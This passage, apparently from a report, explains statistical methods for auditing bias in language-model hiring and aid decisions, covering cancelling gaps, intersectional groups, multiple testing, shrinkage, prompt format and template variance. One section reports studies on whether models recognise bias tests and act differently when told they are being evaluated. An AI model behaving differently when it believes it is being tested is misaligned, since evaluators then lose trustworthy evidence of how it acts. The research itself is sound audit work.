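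An earlier audit of a much larger set of jobs fits this explanation. For each of 332,044 real job postings, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several mid-sized open-source models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get an interview. Most models favoured men overall, especially for better-paid work, but the pattern across occupations was much the same as in the later experiment, with women receiving fewer callbacks in male-dominated occupations and more in female-associated ones. The mix of jobs is unlikely to explain every contradiction, though, because studies also differ in the models they test and the tasks they set.

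Some jobs do not follow the pattern of their group. In the study of more than 14,000 Mexican CVs by Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), primary school teaching fitted the pattern, but chief financial officer did not, because women had the advantage. An auditor who averaged that job with truck driving as "male-dominated" would hide the exception, just as averaging all jobs hides the pattern.

### When race and gender combine

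People belong to several groups at once, so biases for and against different groups can also cancel out in an average. An and colleagues (2025) tested five leading language models and found that they favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) presents the result as a reason to examine race and gender together.

A separate audit of each attribute could miss such a disadvantage. Suppose a model selects 50% of White men, 44% of Black men, 52% of White women and 58% of Black women, with equal numbers in each group. An auditor comparing races would find that the model selects 51% of both White and Black applicants, and would report no racial gap. An auditor comparing genders would find that it selects 55% of women and 47% of men, and would report an advantage for women. Both reports would be accurate, but neither would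 reveal that the selection rate for Black men is 6 points lower than for White men. Among women, the racial gap is 6 points in the other direction, so the two gaps cancel, as they did for truck drivers and nurses.

A model can pass separate audits for race and gender and still be biased against particular combinations of the two. In an extreme case, it could select 60% of White men and Black women but only 40% of Black men and White women. If the four groups were the same size, the selection rate would be 50% for men, women, Black applicants and White applicants.

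### What smaller groups cost

Auditors can divide their data too finely, because each division leaves fewer people in every group and makes a real gap harder to distinguish from luck. If only 30 men and 30 women had applied to drive trucks, and the model had selected 18 of the men and 12 of the women, the impact ratio would still be 0.67, but z would fall from 2.83 to 1.55. The job would then pass the significance test, even though the disadvantage to each woman would be just as large.

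The 30-applicant minimum in the pymetrics study is low enough that sizable gaps can go uncounted. If a position has 30 Black applicants and several thousand White applicants, and the model recommends 58% of the White applicants, the gap is significant only if the rate for Black applicants falls to about 41%, an impact ratio of about 0.70. Any ratio between 0.70 and 0.80 would fail the four-fifths rule but still not count as adverse impact. In the merged data, by contrast, there are so many applications that the gap of 5.8 points is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't count because it passes the four-fifths rule.

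Experiments also run short of data, even though auditors can generate as many résumés as their budgets allow. The 35,280 résumés, spread over six models and 98 occupations, come to 60 for each model in each occupation, and so at most 30 for each gender. An auditor would need about 1,700 résumés for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4.8 percentage points when about half of applicants pass. The researchers could use fewer because scores carry more information than pass-or-fail decisions, and scoring the same document under both genders removes some of the noise. Even so, their evidence is much stronger for groups of occupations than for any one model in any one job.

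Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. Even if the pymetrics models had treated everyone alike, testing 772 positions could have flagged a few dozen by chance, though the four-fifths threshold would have excluded some of those. Correcting for this reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82. The correction aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the positions it flags, or about four in 82, but some of the 54 positions it removed probably had real disparities. A regulator deciding where to look can tolerate more false alarms than a researcher estimating how common the problem is. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may be equally relevant to enforcement, since the EEOC can choose to investigate particular employers whose positions show adverse impact.

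Correction works only if the auditor reports how many groups were tested, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as being over 40 or having a degree, divide applicants into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An average pymetrics position, with 2,404 applications, would have an average of between two and three applications per combination. If the auditor may also define a group by only some of the characteristics, such as everyone over 40 without a degree, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible groups. Testing all of them at the 5% level would give nearly 3,000 false alarms on average if no group had any disadvantage. Someone who wanted to show that a model was biased could report only those false alarms, and readers would be misled unless they asked about the groups left out.

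Someone who wanted to clear the model of bias could use the same freedom. Merging truck drivers with nurses makes both gaps disappear, and splitting a job can hide a gap too. Suppose the employer divides the truck-driving job into four regional vacancies, each with 25 men and 25 women, and the model selects 15 of the men and 10 of the women in each. The ratio is still 0.67 in every vacancy, but z is only 1.41, so none shows adverse impact. Each vacancy would also fall short of 30 applicants of either sex.

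Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the groups before seeing the results. Elass and colleagues at Bocconi University in Milan registered plans in May 2024 for the experiment that became *Automating inequality?* (Elass 2024, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*). The public entry lists the main comparisons as gender differences in the résumés that models write and in the rates at which they select them, "across various occupations". It doesn't include the 10% and 80% thresholds, and the registry keeps the detailed analysis plan private, so readers can't tell from the public entry alone whether the researchers fixed those thresholds in advance. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi provide better reassurance, because they found the same pattern with different models and real job postings. That would be unlikely if the groups had been chosen to suit one set of results.

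Auditors can also look for hidden gaps without singling out any group. They square each job's z value and add the squares, so that gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. For the truck drivers and nurses, this gives 8 + 8 = 16. If neither job had a gap, a sum that large would occur about three times in 10,000. When one job has been split into several, the auditor instead adds the z values with their signs and divides by the square root of the number of jobs. For the four regional vacancies, that gives 4 × 1.41 / 2, or 2.83, the same as for the undivided job. An employer would find it hard to hide a gap from both calculations by merging or splitting jobs. But neither calculation identifies the job responsible, and a vacancy with 25 applicants of each sex has too little data of its own to show whether it is responsible.

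## Using many cases to judge one

When a case has too little data, an auditor can still learn about it from other cases. If a model treats men and women alike in nearly all other vacancies, a gap in a vacancy with 25 applicants of each sex is probably luck. If the model shows large gaps in half of the others, the same gap looks much more suspicious.

Economists first worked out how to do this for human employers. Correspondence audits such as the 2004 experiment send each employer too few applications to show which ones discriminate, but regulators have to decide which employers to investigate. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) developed a way to judge each employer using data from all the employers in an experiment.

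### What four applications can reveal

Kline and Walters assume that each job has one callback probability for applicants with White-sounding names and another for applicants with Black-sounding names. The employer discriminates if the two probabilities differ, even if it has not yet turned anyone away because of the difference.

Suppose every employer receives two applications under White names and two under Black names, and consider only the employers that call back exactly two people. If names make no difference, all six possible pairs of applicants are equally likely. One pair is both White applicants, one is both Black applicants, and four are mixed. Suppose that, of 100 such employers, 50 call only the White applicants, 40 call one of each, and 10 call only the Black applicants. Employers that ignore names would call a mixed pair two-thirds of the time, so at most about 60 employers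 can be ignoring names, since 60 would already account for all 40 mixed pairs. Those 60 would call only the White applicants about 10 times by chance. At least 40 of the 50 employers that called only the White applicants, or 80%, must then discriminate, although nobody can tell which ones.

Kline and Walters call this "indirect evidence", because most of the information about one employer comes from the others. They applied a more elaborate version to three earlier experiments. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, at least 72% of the jobs that called back both White applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating, compared with at least 13% of all jobs. In a 2015 experiment by Nunley and colleagues, which covered 2,305 jobs for recent graduates, at least 85% of the jobs with that callback pattern were discriminating. Most employers barely discriminated and a few did so heavily.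 In the third experiment, researchers sent eight applications to each of 802 jobs in Mexico City and found an average gap of about 3 percentage points in favour of women. That average combined jobs that discriminated in opposite directions, at least 19% against men and at least 9% against women.

Such figures depend on how the researchers model the whole population of employers. To study what a regulator could do, Kline and Walters fitted the 2015 data with a simpler model, in which an employer either ignores race or discriminates to one fixed degree. Under this model, an estimated 17% of employers discriminate, and the probability that an employer who called both White applicants and neither Black applicant is one of them is only 62%. The other method gave "at least 85%", so an employer facing an investigation could fairly ask which figure applies.

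### False accusations and missed offenders

Even a fairly accurate test can produce many false accusations when discrimination is rare. Suppose an auditor tests a hiring model in 1,000 positions, and the model discriminates in 100 of them. The test flags 60% of those 100 positions and 5% of the other 900. That makes 60 correct flags and 45 false ones, so only 57% of its flags are correct. A stricter test that flags 35% of the first group and 1% of the second would produce 35 correct flags and 9 false ones, so about 80% of its flags would be correct. But it would miss 65 of the 100 true cases, compared with 40 for the first test.

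The base rate, meaning the share of positions in which the model discriminates, matters as much as the test. If the model discriminated in only 2% of positions, the first test would flag 12 true cases and 49 false ones, so only about 20% of flagged positions would be true cases. An auditor with only one position to look at cannot estimate the base rate.

Kline and Walters found a similar trade-off for employers. With four applications per job, a regulator who investigates only when the probability of discrimination is at least 80% makes almost no false accusations but catches almost nobody. A conventional significance test at the 1% level would lead to more investigations, most of them mistaken, because it amounts to investigating employers whose probability of discrimination is as low as 33%.

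Sending ten applications per job helps considerably. At the 80% threshold, the regulator would investigate about 7.5% of the employers that discriminate and fewer than 0.2% of those that don't. If 170 of 1,000 employers discriminate, it would correctly investigate about 13, mistakenly investigate fewer than two, and miss about 157. The regulator could catch about 10% of the employers that discriminate by giving the stronger résumés to the Black applicants, since there are fewer innocent explanations for an employer still preferring the White applicants.

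The right threshold depends on what an investigation costs and how well the regulator knows the population. Knowledge of the population matters less when the threshold is strict. Kline and Walters calculated that a regulator who prepared for the worst population consistent with the data would raise the threshold only from 80% to 83%. The difference would be much larger for a regulator willing to investigate at 40%.

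### Pulling a noisy estimate towards the mean

An auditor usually wants to know how large a gap is as well as whether it exists. The largest gaps in a set of noisy results tend to be overestimates, because luck helped to make them the largest. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each result towards the mean of all the cases, and it pulls noisier results further:

estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (y − m)

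where y is the gap observed in one case, s is its standard error, m is the mean gap across all cases, and τ is the spread (standard deviation) of the true gaps. Suppose the mean gap is 2 percentage points, the true spread is 3, and one résumé shows a gap of 14 with a standard error of 6. The fraction is 9 / (9 + 36), or 0.2, so the estimate is 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.4 points.

On its own, this résumé gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 26 points, which excludes zero. After shrinkage, there is a 95% probability that the true gap is between about −1 and 10 points. The gap is still very likely above zero, but almost certainly smaller than 14.

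The auditor has to estimate τ from the same results. The variance of the observed gaps is the variance of the true gaps plus that of the noise, so the auditor subtracts the noise variance from the observed variance. If the observed gaps have a variance of 45 and the noise accounts for 36, the true variance is 9 and τ is 3. A precise estimate requires many cases. With 100 résumés, the margin of error on that 9 would be about 12.5, so the auditor couldn't be sure that the true gaps differ at all. With 1,000 résumés, it would be about 4.

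The formula works best when the true gaps follow a bell curve, but in discrimination they often don't. Suppose the gap is 11 points in 10% of cases and 1 point in the rest. The mean is still 2 and the spread still 3, so the formula still gives 4.4 for the résumé with an observed gap of 14. But no case has a gap near 4.4. Applying Bayes' rule to the two possible values shows that the résumé is about equally likely to have a gap of 11 points or 1 point. An auditor who reported 4.4 would imply that the bias is certainly mild, when there is about an even chance that it is serious.

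### Grading large American employers

The experiment with 83,000 applications that Bommasani and colleagues used for comparison was designed to judge individual companies. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different county, at each of 108 Fortune 500 companies. They tried to send four pairs of applications for each job, with one White-sounding and one Black-sounding name in each pair.

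Employers contacted applicants with Black-sounding names 2.1 percentage points less often on average than applicants with white-sounding names. After Kline and colleagues removed the noise, the gap still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across companies. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, allowing a false discovery rate (the expected share of accusations that are wrong) of 5%, so at least 22 of the accusations should be correct.

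The gender results show how much the base rate matters. The average gender gap was close to zero, but gender gaps varied more between companies than racial gaps did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Even so, at the same false discovery rate, the researchers could identify only one company that discriminated against men and none against women. They explain that fewer companies appear to discriminate by gender, so accusing any one of them requires stronger evidence against that company.

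A second paper, *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024), named the companies and graded 97 of them. The typical company contacted White applicants about 10% more often than Black applicants, but the typical standard error was just as large, so a ranking by the raw gaps would have been mostly noise. Kline and colleagues instead calculated, for each pair of companies, the probability that one was more biased than the other. They counted a wrong ordering as four times as bad as a right one was good, so their rule was to separate two companies only when that probability was at least 80%. They then chose the grades that best satisfied this rule for all the companies at once.

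The researchers sorted the 97 companies into only three grades. Two car-industry companies, Genuine Parts and AutoNation, received the worst grade, 14 received the best, and the other 81 fell in between. The average gap was 24% for the worst grade and 3% for the best. The researchers expect these grades to put 3.9% of all pairs of companies in the wrong order, compared with 27% if they had given every company its own rank. AutoNation had the largest raw gap, but Genuine Parts ranked as more biased because its estimate was more precise and so shrank less.

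The simple shrinkage formula ranked companies less accurately here than the raw gaps did. It assumes that the size of a true gap is unrelated to how noisy its estimate is, but companies with noisier estimates also tended to discriminate more. The formula therefore shrank the gaps of the worst offenders too much, and the researchers had to model the relationship explicitly. Audits of language models are likely to face the same problem, because a borderline résumé gives noisier results than one the model shortlists 99% of the time and also leaves more room for a name to matter.

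### Rerunning the model

Economists depend on indirect evidence partly because hundreds of applications for one job would overwhelm the employer, but software can process that many. Bommasani and colleagues, for example, could calculate what pymetrics would have recommended if applicants had applied for other positions.

More runs reduce the standard error, so the formula gives more weight to the case's own result. When a model shortlists a résumé about half the time, a standard error of 6 points corresponds to about 140 runs under each name. With 16 times as many runs, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the weight on the résumé's own result rises from 20% to 80%. If the observed gap were still 14 points, the estimate would be 11.6 points.

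That takes about 2,200 runs per name, which is easy for one résumé but adds up to more than four million runs for a thousand. An auditor can avoid most of these runs by testing every case briefly and then retesting only the ones that were flagged. In the earlier example, the first test flagged 60 true cases and 45 false ones. If the auditor repeats the same test on those 105 positions with fresh runs, it should flag 36 of the true cases and about two of the false ones, so a position flagged twice is a true case about 94% of the time. The stricter single test found almost as many true cases, 35, but also flagged nine false ones.

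Rerunning cases helps only if chance caused the false alarms. If the model reacted to an old-fashioned name on a recent graduate's résumé, it will react the same way in every rerun, and the auditor needs different names. Reruns also add little at temperature 0, where the model's answers barely vary. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* adapts the design of Kline, Rose and Walters to language models at that setting and uses four different pairs of applicants for each job posting.

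Rerunning doesn't help an auditor decide which cases to pool. Pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the auditor has no reason to expect any case to differ from the others in a particular direction. An auditor would expect truck drivers and nurses to have opposite gaps, and shrinking both gaps towards a common mean of zero would understate them. The auditor could instead shrink each job towards the mean for similar jobs, but small groups have unreliable means. Kline and colleagues had this problem with industries, many of which contained only three of the companies they studied. They estimated both how much industries differ from one another and how much companies differ within an industry, so their estimates for a small industry also drew on evidence from the others.

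### An objection to being judged by others

Using industries made the grades more informative. The new version had four grades, which explained about 70% of the variation in discrimination between companies, up from 25%. It also gave Disney the worst grade, although Disney had contacted Black applicants slightly more often than White ones. Most of the Disney jobs in the sample were in shops, and other retailers in its group discriminated heavily. Disney's own result was very noisy, with a standard error twice the size of the gap in contact rates, so the calculation relied mainly on those retailers.

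Disney could reasonably object that it should be judged on its own conduct. Some of the Mexican employers would have an even stronger objection. Kline and Walters estimated that an employer who called back one woman and none of the other seven applicants was at least 90% likely to be discriminating against men. But half the applicants were women, so a single callback had a 50% chance of going to a woman even if the employer ignored sex, and almost all of the evidence against that employer came from other employers.

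The usual reply is that ignoring the other cases is not neutral either. Raw results exaggerate the extremes, so an auditor who relies on them will accuse more companies because of bad luck, and shrinkage protects most of those companies. This is a good argument for using shrinkage to decide whom to investigate, where any rule will make mistakes and the aim is to make fewer. It is a much weaker argument for using it to punish one company. Kline and colleagues say that their grades are not findings that any company broke the law, and suggest using them to direct investigations that could produce further evidence. They also accept that using industry averages may make the estimates worse for companies that are unusual in their industry.

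In an audit of a language model, the applicant may have the most reason to object to this adjustment. Her résumé showed a gap of 14 points, but the auditor reports 4.4 because the model treated other people better. If the formula's assumptions hold, the lower figure is closer to the truth on average across all résumés that show a gap of 14. But she may be an unusual applicant with few comparable cases, and that is when moving the estimate towards the mean is most likely to be wrong. She also has a remedy that Disney lacked, since the auditor can rerun her résumé until the other cases hardly affect the estimate. Until then, the auditor should report both figures so that she can see how much the other cases changed hers.

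## Why the verdict depends on how the question is asked

Thousands of reruns can give a precise answer, but only to the question the auditor asked the model. Employers may ask a model to score each applicant, give a yes or no, or rank everyone who applied that week. An auditor has to choose one of these formats and an exact wording before collecting any responses. If a different format or wording would have produced a different result, collecting more responses with the same ones won't reveal it.

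### One applicant at a time or two side by side

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) tested two formats on the same CVs. In the first, 22 models read a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and chose the better candidate. Each pair of CVs appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. In about 30,700 decisions across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. In the second format, the models scored each CV alone from 1 to 10. Women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher on average, and no individual model showed a significant gap.

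If the models' choices had depended only on their scores, a gap that small would have led them to choose the woman roughly 53% of the time. Comparing two people directly therefore seems to strengthen the preference for women. One plausible reason is that a model forced to choose between two nearly equal CVs has little basis for deciding, so even a name can change the result. Rozado matched the CVs closely, and the effect may be smaller when one applicant is clearly better.

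The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time and the woman 56.9% of the time, which implies that they chose the woman about 70% of the time when she came first and about 43% when she came second. An auditor who always listed the man first would have concluded that the same models favoured men.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

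Earlier audits had found biases in opposite directions, sometimes in the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether the audit format could explain this. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, and combined them with names signalling four races and two genders to make 600 versions. Fourteen models then rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

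Some groups were transparent tests, in which the appeals were identical except for the names. Others were disguised, with a different story for each person. Lukk rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often with each story, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of race over the whole set even though no single prompt looks like a test of bias.

When the models rated appeals one at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 more and Asian claimants 0.05 more. When they ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White claimants. Hispanic claimants were 0.044 positions below White claimants, though the interval for that gap just included zero, and there was no clear gap for Black claimants. The direction of the gap for Asian claimants therefore depended on the format. Both effects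 are small. Moving one Asian claimant in 15 down one place would produce the whole ranking gap.

How the models divided money depended heavily on whether the test was disguised. In transparent tests of race or gender, the typical model gave everyone an equal share every time. In disguised tests, it did so for 2% of the race groups and 28% of the gender groups. The average gap between races rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between genders from $25 to $102. The reason people needed help mattered much more than race or gender. People whose hardship had an outside cause received $469 more than people who had brought it on themselves.

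Noise may account for part of the increase from $36 to $121. Both figures average the size of each model's gap and ignore its direction, so random errors add to the average instead of cancelling out. If a model had no bias but its measured gap had a standard error of $100, the size of the gap would still average about $80. Disguised groups are noisier because the stories differ, whereas a model that always splits the money equally produces no noise.

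### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

Two months later, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal would also appear in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models. For each of hiring, lending and medical triage, they gave 12 applicant profiles the same 40 names Lukk had used and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four applicants. Their main test, fixed in advance, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changed between rating and ranking. The gap changed by only 0.01 standard deviations, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction.

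A result like this may only mean that the audit was too small. The 95% interval for the main test, −0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations, was wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on three further checks.

The most informative test was an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out an effect of zero, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out an effect large enough to matter. The auditor first sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the auditor can reject an effect of that size or larger at the 5% level. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two 5% tests, one in each direction.

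Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The small rating advantage for Black job applicants had a 90% interval that ended at 0.084 points, just inside the margin. The first ranking test failed because its interval extended to 0.174 positions. They then added 600 groups of applicants to the original 150, which lowered the upper end of the interval to 0.052. They disclosed that they decided to add these groups after seeing the first estimate, so the result is somewhat weaker than one planned from the start.

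The next check used planted disparities, biases of known size that an auditor inserts. If an audit can't find a bias that is certainly there, its failure to find others is weak evidence that they don't exist. Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of four sizes in the triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 standard deviations from a planted 0.50, and 0.19 from a planted 0.25. The estimates for planted gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 were 0.08 and 0.03, but both intervals included zero. Lukk's ranking penalty was only about 0.06 standard deviations, so this check shows that the method works for larger gaps than the one in dispute.

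Finally, they ran Lukk's own appeals on their five models. The models favoured Black claimants by 0.193 points when rating and placed Asian claimants 0.064 positions lower when ranking, the same directions as before. Both intervals included zero, so the results support Lukk's finding only weakly and don't fully replicate it.

### What the second study excludes

The later results rule out a rating advantage as large as Lukk's in all three domains, but not a smaller one. In lending, ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.045 points, about the same as in hiring and half of what Lukk found. That gap was about three standard errors from zero, although it too was not statistically significant after correction. These results suggest a small advantage more than they suggest none. The advantage may not carry over to systems that let the model reason first, because when Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning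 on for two of the models, the hiring gap fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points.

The evidence on rankings is less settled. The detection floors (the smallest effects the audit could reliably have found) were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, both well above the gap of 0.067 positions that Lukk found for Asian claimants. The hiring result excludes a gap of that size, but only between Black and White applicants, and Lukk found no ranking gap for Black claimants. An equally precise test for Asian applicants would bear more directly on Lukk's result.

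The two studies also differed in that Lukk required a strict order, while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. This choice can change the result substantially. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) asked nine open-weight models to compare Australian résumés that differed only in a closing section, which could hint at the applicant's ethnic background. When ties were forbidden, the models appeared to discriminate severely, with an impact ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo comparison candidate. But the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first when forced to choose, and when ties were allowed, seven of the nine rated at least 94% of the pairs as ties.

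Ties probably don't explain the whole disagreement, however. The five newer models were allowed to give ties in the disguised groups but never did, so requiring a strict order there should make little difference. Yet Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated the ranking penalty for Asian claimants in Lukk's data and found that it was larger in disguised groups (0.075 positions) than in transparent ones (0.050).

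They suspect that something about the aid appeals produces the reversal, but call this a conjecture. The choice of models could also be responsible. They note that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that the direction of racial bias differed between older and newer models. Running both the appeals and the job applications on both sets of models, with and without ties, could separate these explanations. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that format can reverse a small bias, but not that it usually does.

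### Whether models recognise a test of bias

Lukk suggests that models may split money equally in transparent tests because they recognise a test of bias. As evidence, Lukk points out that models almost never split the money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of the hardship. But a cause, unlike a name, can be a reason to give someone more, so models that treat equal claims equally would produce the same contrast. Lukk also raises this possibility.

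Vohra and Ravikiran had a better comparison in groups of applications that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. The models tied the applications in all of these groups, just as they did in all the groups where the names signalled different races. Otherwise identical content is therefore enough to explain the ties. This doesn't rule out that the models recognised a test, though, because they described the hobby groups as tests of fairness or bias just as often as the race groups, 89% of the time.

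Recognition is hard to measure. In a new session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. When they offered a list of answers that included a fairness test, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised groups, but also for 74% of the placebo groups, which contained no contrast between races or genders. When the models answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised groups and 5% of the placebo groups. The models evidently chose the fairness test because it was listed, and the disguise seems to have worked.

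Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied bias that comes from a model's own values and found that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes remarked that they were being tested, with little effect on what they did. Both findings could be right, since only an explicit notice changes the prompt. Either way, a transparent test mostly shows how a model treats identical applications side by side, which an employer will rarely send it, so auditors need more realistic tasks to learn how it treats the applications it usually receives.

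### Why more responses can't replace more templates

Even within one format, an auditor has to choose how to word the prompt. In their second study of pain treatment, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of 1,386 comparisons between patients remained statistically significant after correction. On cases written by clinicians, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. This is strong evidence of equal pain ratings, but it all comes from a single prompt. The study didn't test whether the result would hold if a hospital worded its request differently or asked the model to rank patients.

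A template is a prompt with blanks for details such as the applicant's name. Suppose the auditor wants the average gap over all the templates that employers might reasonably use, and tests a random sample of them. If every template gets the same number of responses, the variance of the estimate is

variance = σ²(template) / number of templates + σ²(response) / total number of responses

where σ(template) is the spread of the true result from one template to another, and σ(response) is the spread of individual responses to the same template. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a longer version with further terms, for example for the choice of model that scores the answers.

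Suppose the template spread is 5 percentage points, the response spread is 50, and the auditor can afford 2,000 responses. With one template, the variance is 25/1 + 2,500/2,000 = 26.25, and the standard error is 5.1 points. Dividing the same responses among more templates reduces it considerably:

| Templates | Responses per template | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 500 | 2.7 |
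| 10 | 200 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 50 | 1.4 |

Collecting 200,000 responses from one template would reduce the error only to 5.0 points, because the first term does not shrink. An auditor with one template can't detect this problem from the data. The usual calculation uses only the spread of the responses, and gives a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% interval of about ±2 points. That interval is correct for the audited template, but the interval for the average over all templates should be about ±10 points.

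Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect in a math test where each template generates many versions of one problem. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. When they came from only ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time.

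Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of responses per template and ρ is the share of the total variance due to differences between templates. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of unrelated responses that would be equally informative. In Qiu's test, ρ was about 0.74, so ten problems per template gave a design effect of 7.7, and the 100 problems were as informative as about 13 unrelated ones. In the bias example, ρ is only 1%, but m is 2,000, so the design effect is about 21 and the 2,000 responses are as informative as about 96 that each came from a different template.

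### How much wording and context change the result

The spread across templates has to be measured, and it varies a great deal between tests. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, collected 641,600 responses from eight models to 200 statements about stereotypes, using 401 templates that varied the task, the model's assigned role, the point of view and the tone. They then drew many small audits of 200 responses from this collection and compared each audit with the average over 360 of the templates.

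Audits that used a single template missed that average by 10.63 percentage points. Audits that spread the same number of responses at random over all the templates missed it by 1.86 points. Balancing the responses across 18 types of template reduced the error only slightly, to 1.75 points. The single-template audits also ranked a pair of models in the wrong order 20.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the random spread. An auditor with little time to plan can therefore get most of the benefit of balancing by choosing templates at random from a broad collection.

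Most of that error probably came from changes in task, role and tone, because rewording alone had a smaller effect. When Gan and colleagues asked the same question in three equivalent ways, the answer changed in 10.5% of cases. But it also changed in 6.3% of cases when they repeated identical wording three times, so more than half of the apparent effect was noise. Rewording still affected overall scores, and one model's rate of endorsing stereotypes varied by 14 points across five equivalent wordings. Changing the style of the test had a larger effect on comparisons between models, reversing the order of 9 of the 28 pairs.

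These figures describe how often a model endorses stereotypes, and an audit of matched pairs may be less sensitive to wording. If a new wording raises every applicant's score by the same amount, the increase disappears when the auditor subtracts one group's score from the other's. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two rewordings of their hiring question, and the gap between Black and White applicants moved by no more than 0.02 rating points. One rewording at first seemed to produce a gap of 0.32 points against Black applicants, but they found that the Black names in that test happened to be on weaker applications.

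Two paraphrases are too few to show that wording never matters, and other parts of the prompt can change the gap. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive language in a job advertisement led some models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. An auditor who tested only one advertisement could have reported either result, depending on which one they used. Wording mattered little in a safety test that Messing analysed, where it contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while the choice of model to judge the answers contributed 43.8%. An auditor could run a small pilot with several templates and several judges to find out where to spend the budget.

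Background details can matter too. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, placed the same 50 questions about stereotypes in 360 contexts, varying the country, the year, the style of conversation and the observer. Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the share of stereotyped answers by 3 to 9 points in all six models, and the increase was statistically significant in four. In a larger run with 4,229 questions and fewer contexts, the increase was significant in all eight models. Making the observer dissimilar instead of similar raised the share by 13 points in DeepSeek v3.2 but barely changed it in Claude Haiku 4.5.

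These shifts may not all be harmful biases. The prompt asked which answer "most people would consider typical", so a more stereotyped answer about 1990 may be accurate. The same context can also have different effects. Presenting the question as gossip increased stereotyping in five of the six models in the first run, but reduced it in several Llama and Mistral models in the second. An auditor therefore can't test one context and apply a standard adjustment for the others.

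### Errors that all the templates share

Adding templates reduces error only when the templates err in different ways. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, studied templates that state a person's race, as in "a White cartoonist", by having models classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative. On one set of templates, when a sentence mentioned White people, all ten of the models they had trained for this task were less likely to mistake a neutral or negative sentence for a positive one, and most were also more likely to mistake a positive or neutral sentence for a negative one. Taken at face value, these results show that the models were biased against White people.

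Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt this interpretation. English writers often mention race when a person isn't White and leave it out when the person is, a pattern linguists call markedness. "White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, and the models may be reacting to its oddness. This remains a hypothesis, because confirming it would require training a model from scratch on text that states everyone's race consistently. The models were also small, and most were several years old.

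If the hypothesis is correct, a thousand templates of this kind would all be flawed in the same way, and the standard error would shrink around the wrong answer. An auditor couldn't detect the flaw from the standard error, which measures only how much results vary between templates. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest adding versions that leave race unstated, such as "a cartoonist". An auditor can also signal race differently, for example through names. If the apparent bias disappears, the phrasing probably caused it.

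## Whether test results hold in realistic use

Auditors often use short, artificial prompts because they are cheap to run and easy to score. But people mostly encounter a model's bias in stories, cover letters or shortlists. The short tests help an auditor choose a model for such work only if models that show less bias on them also show less bias in the work.

### Short tests and everyday writing

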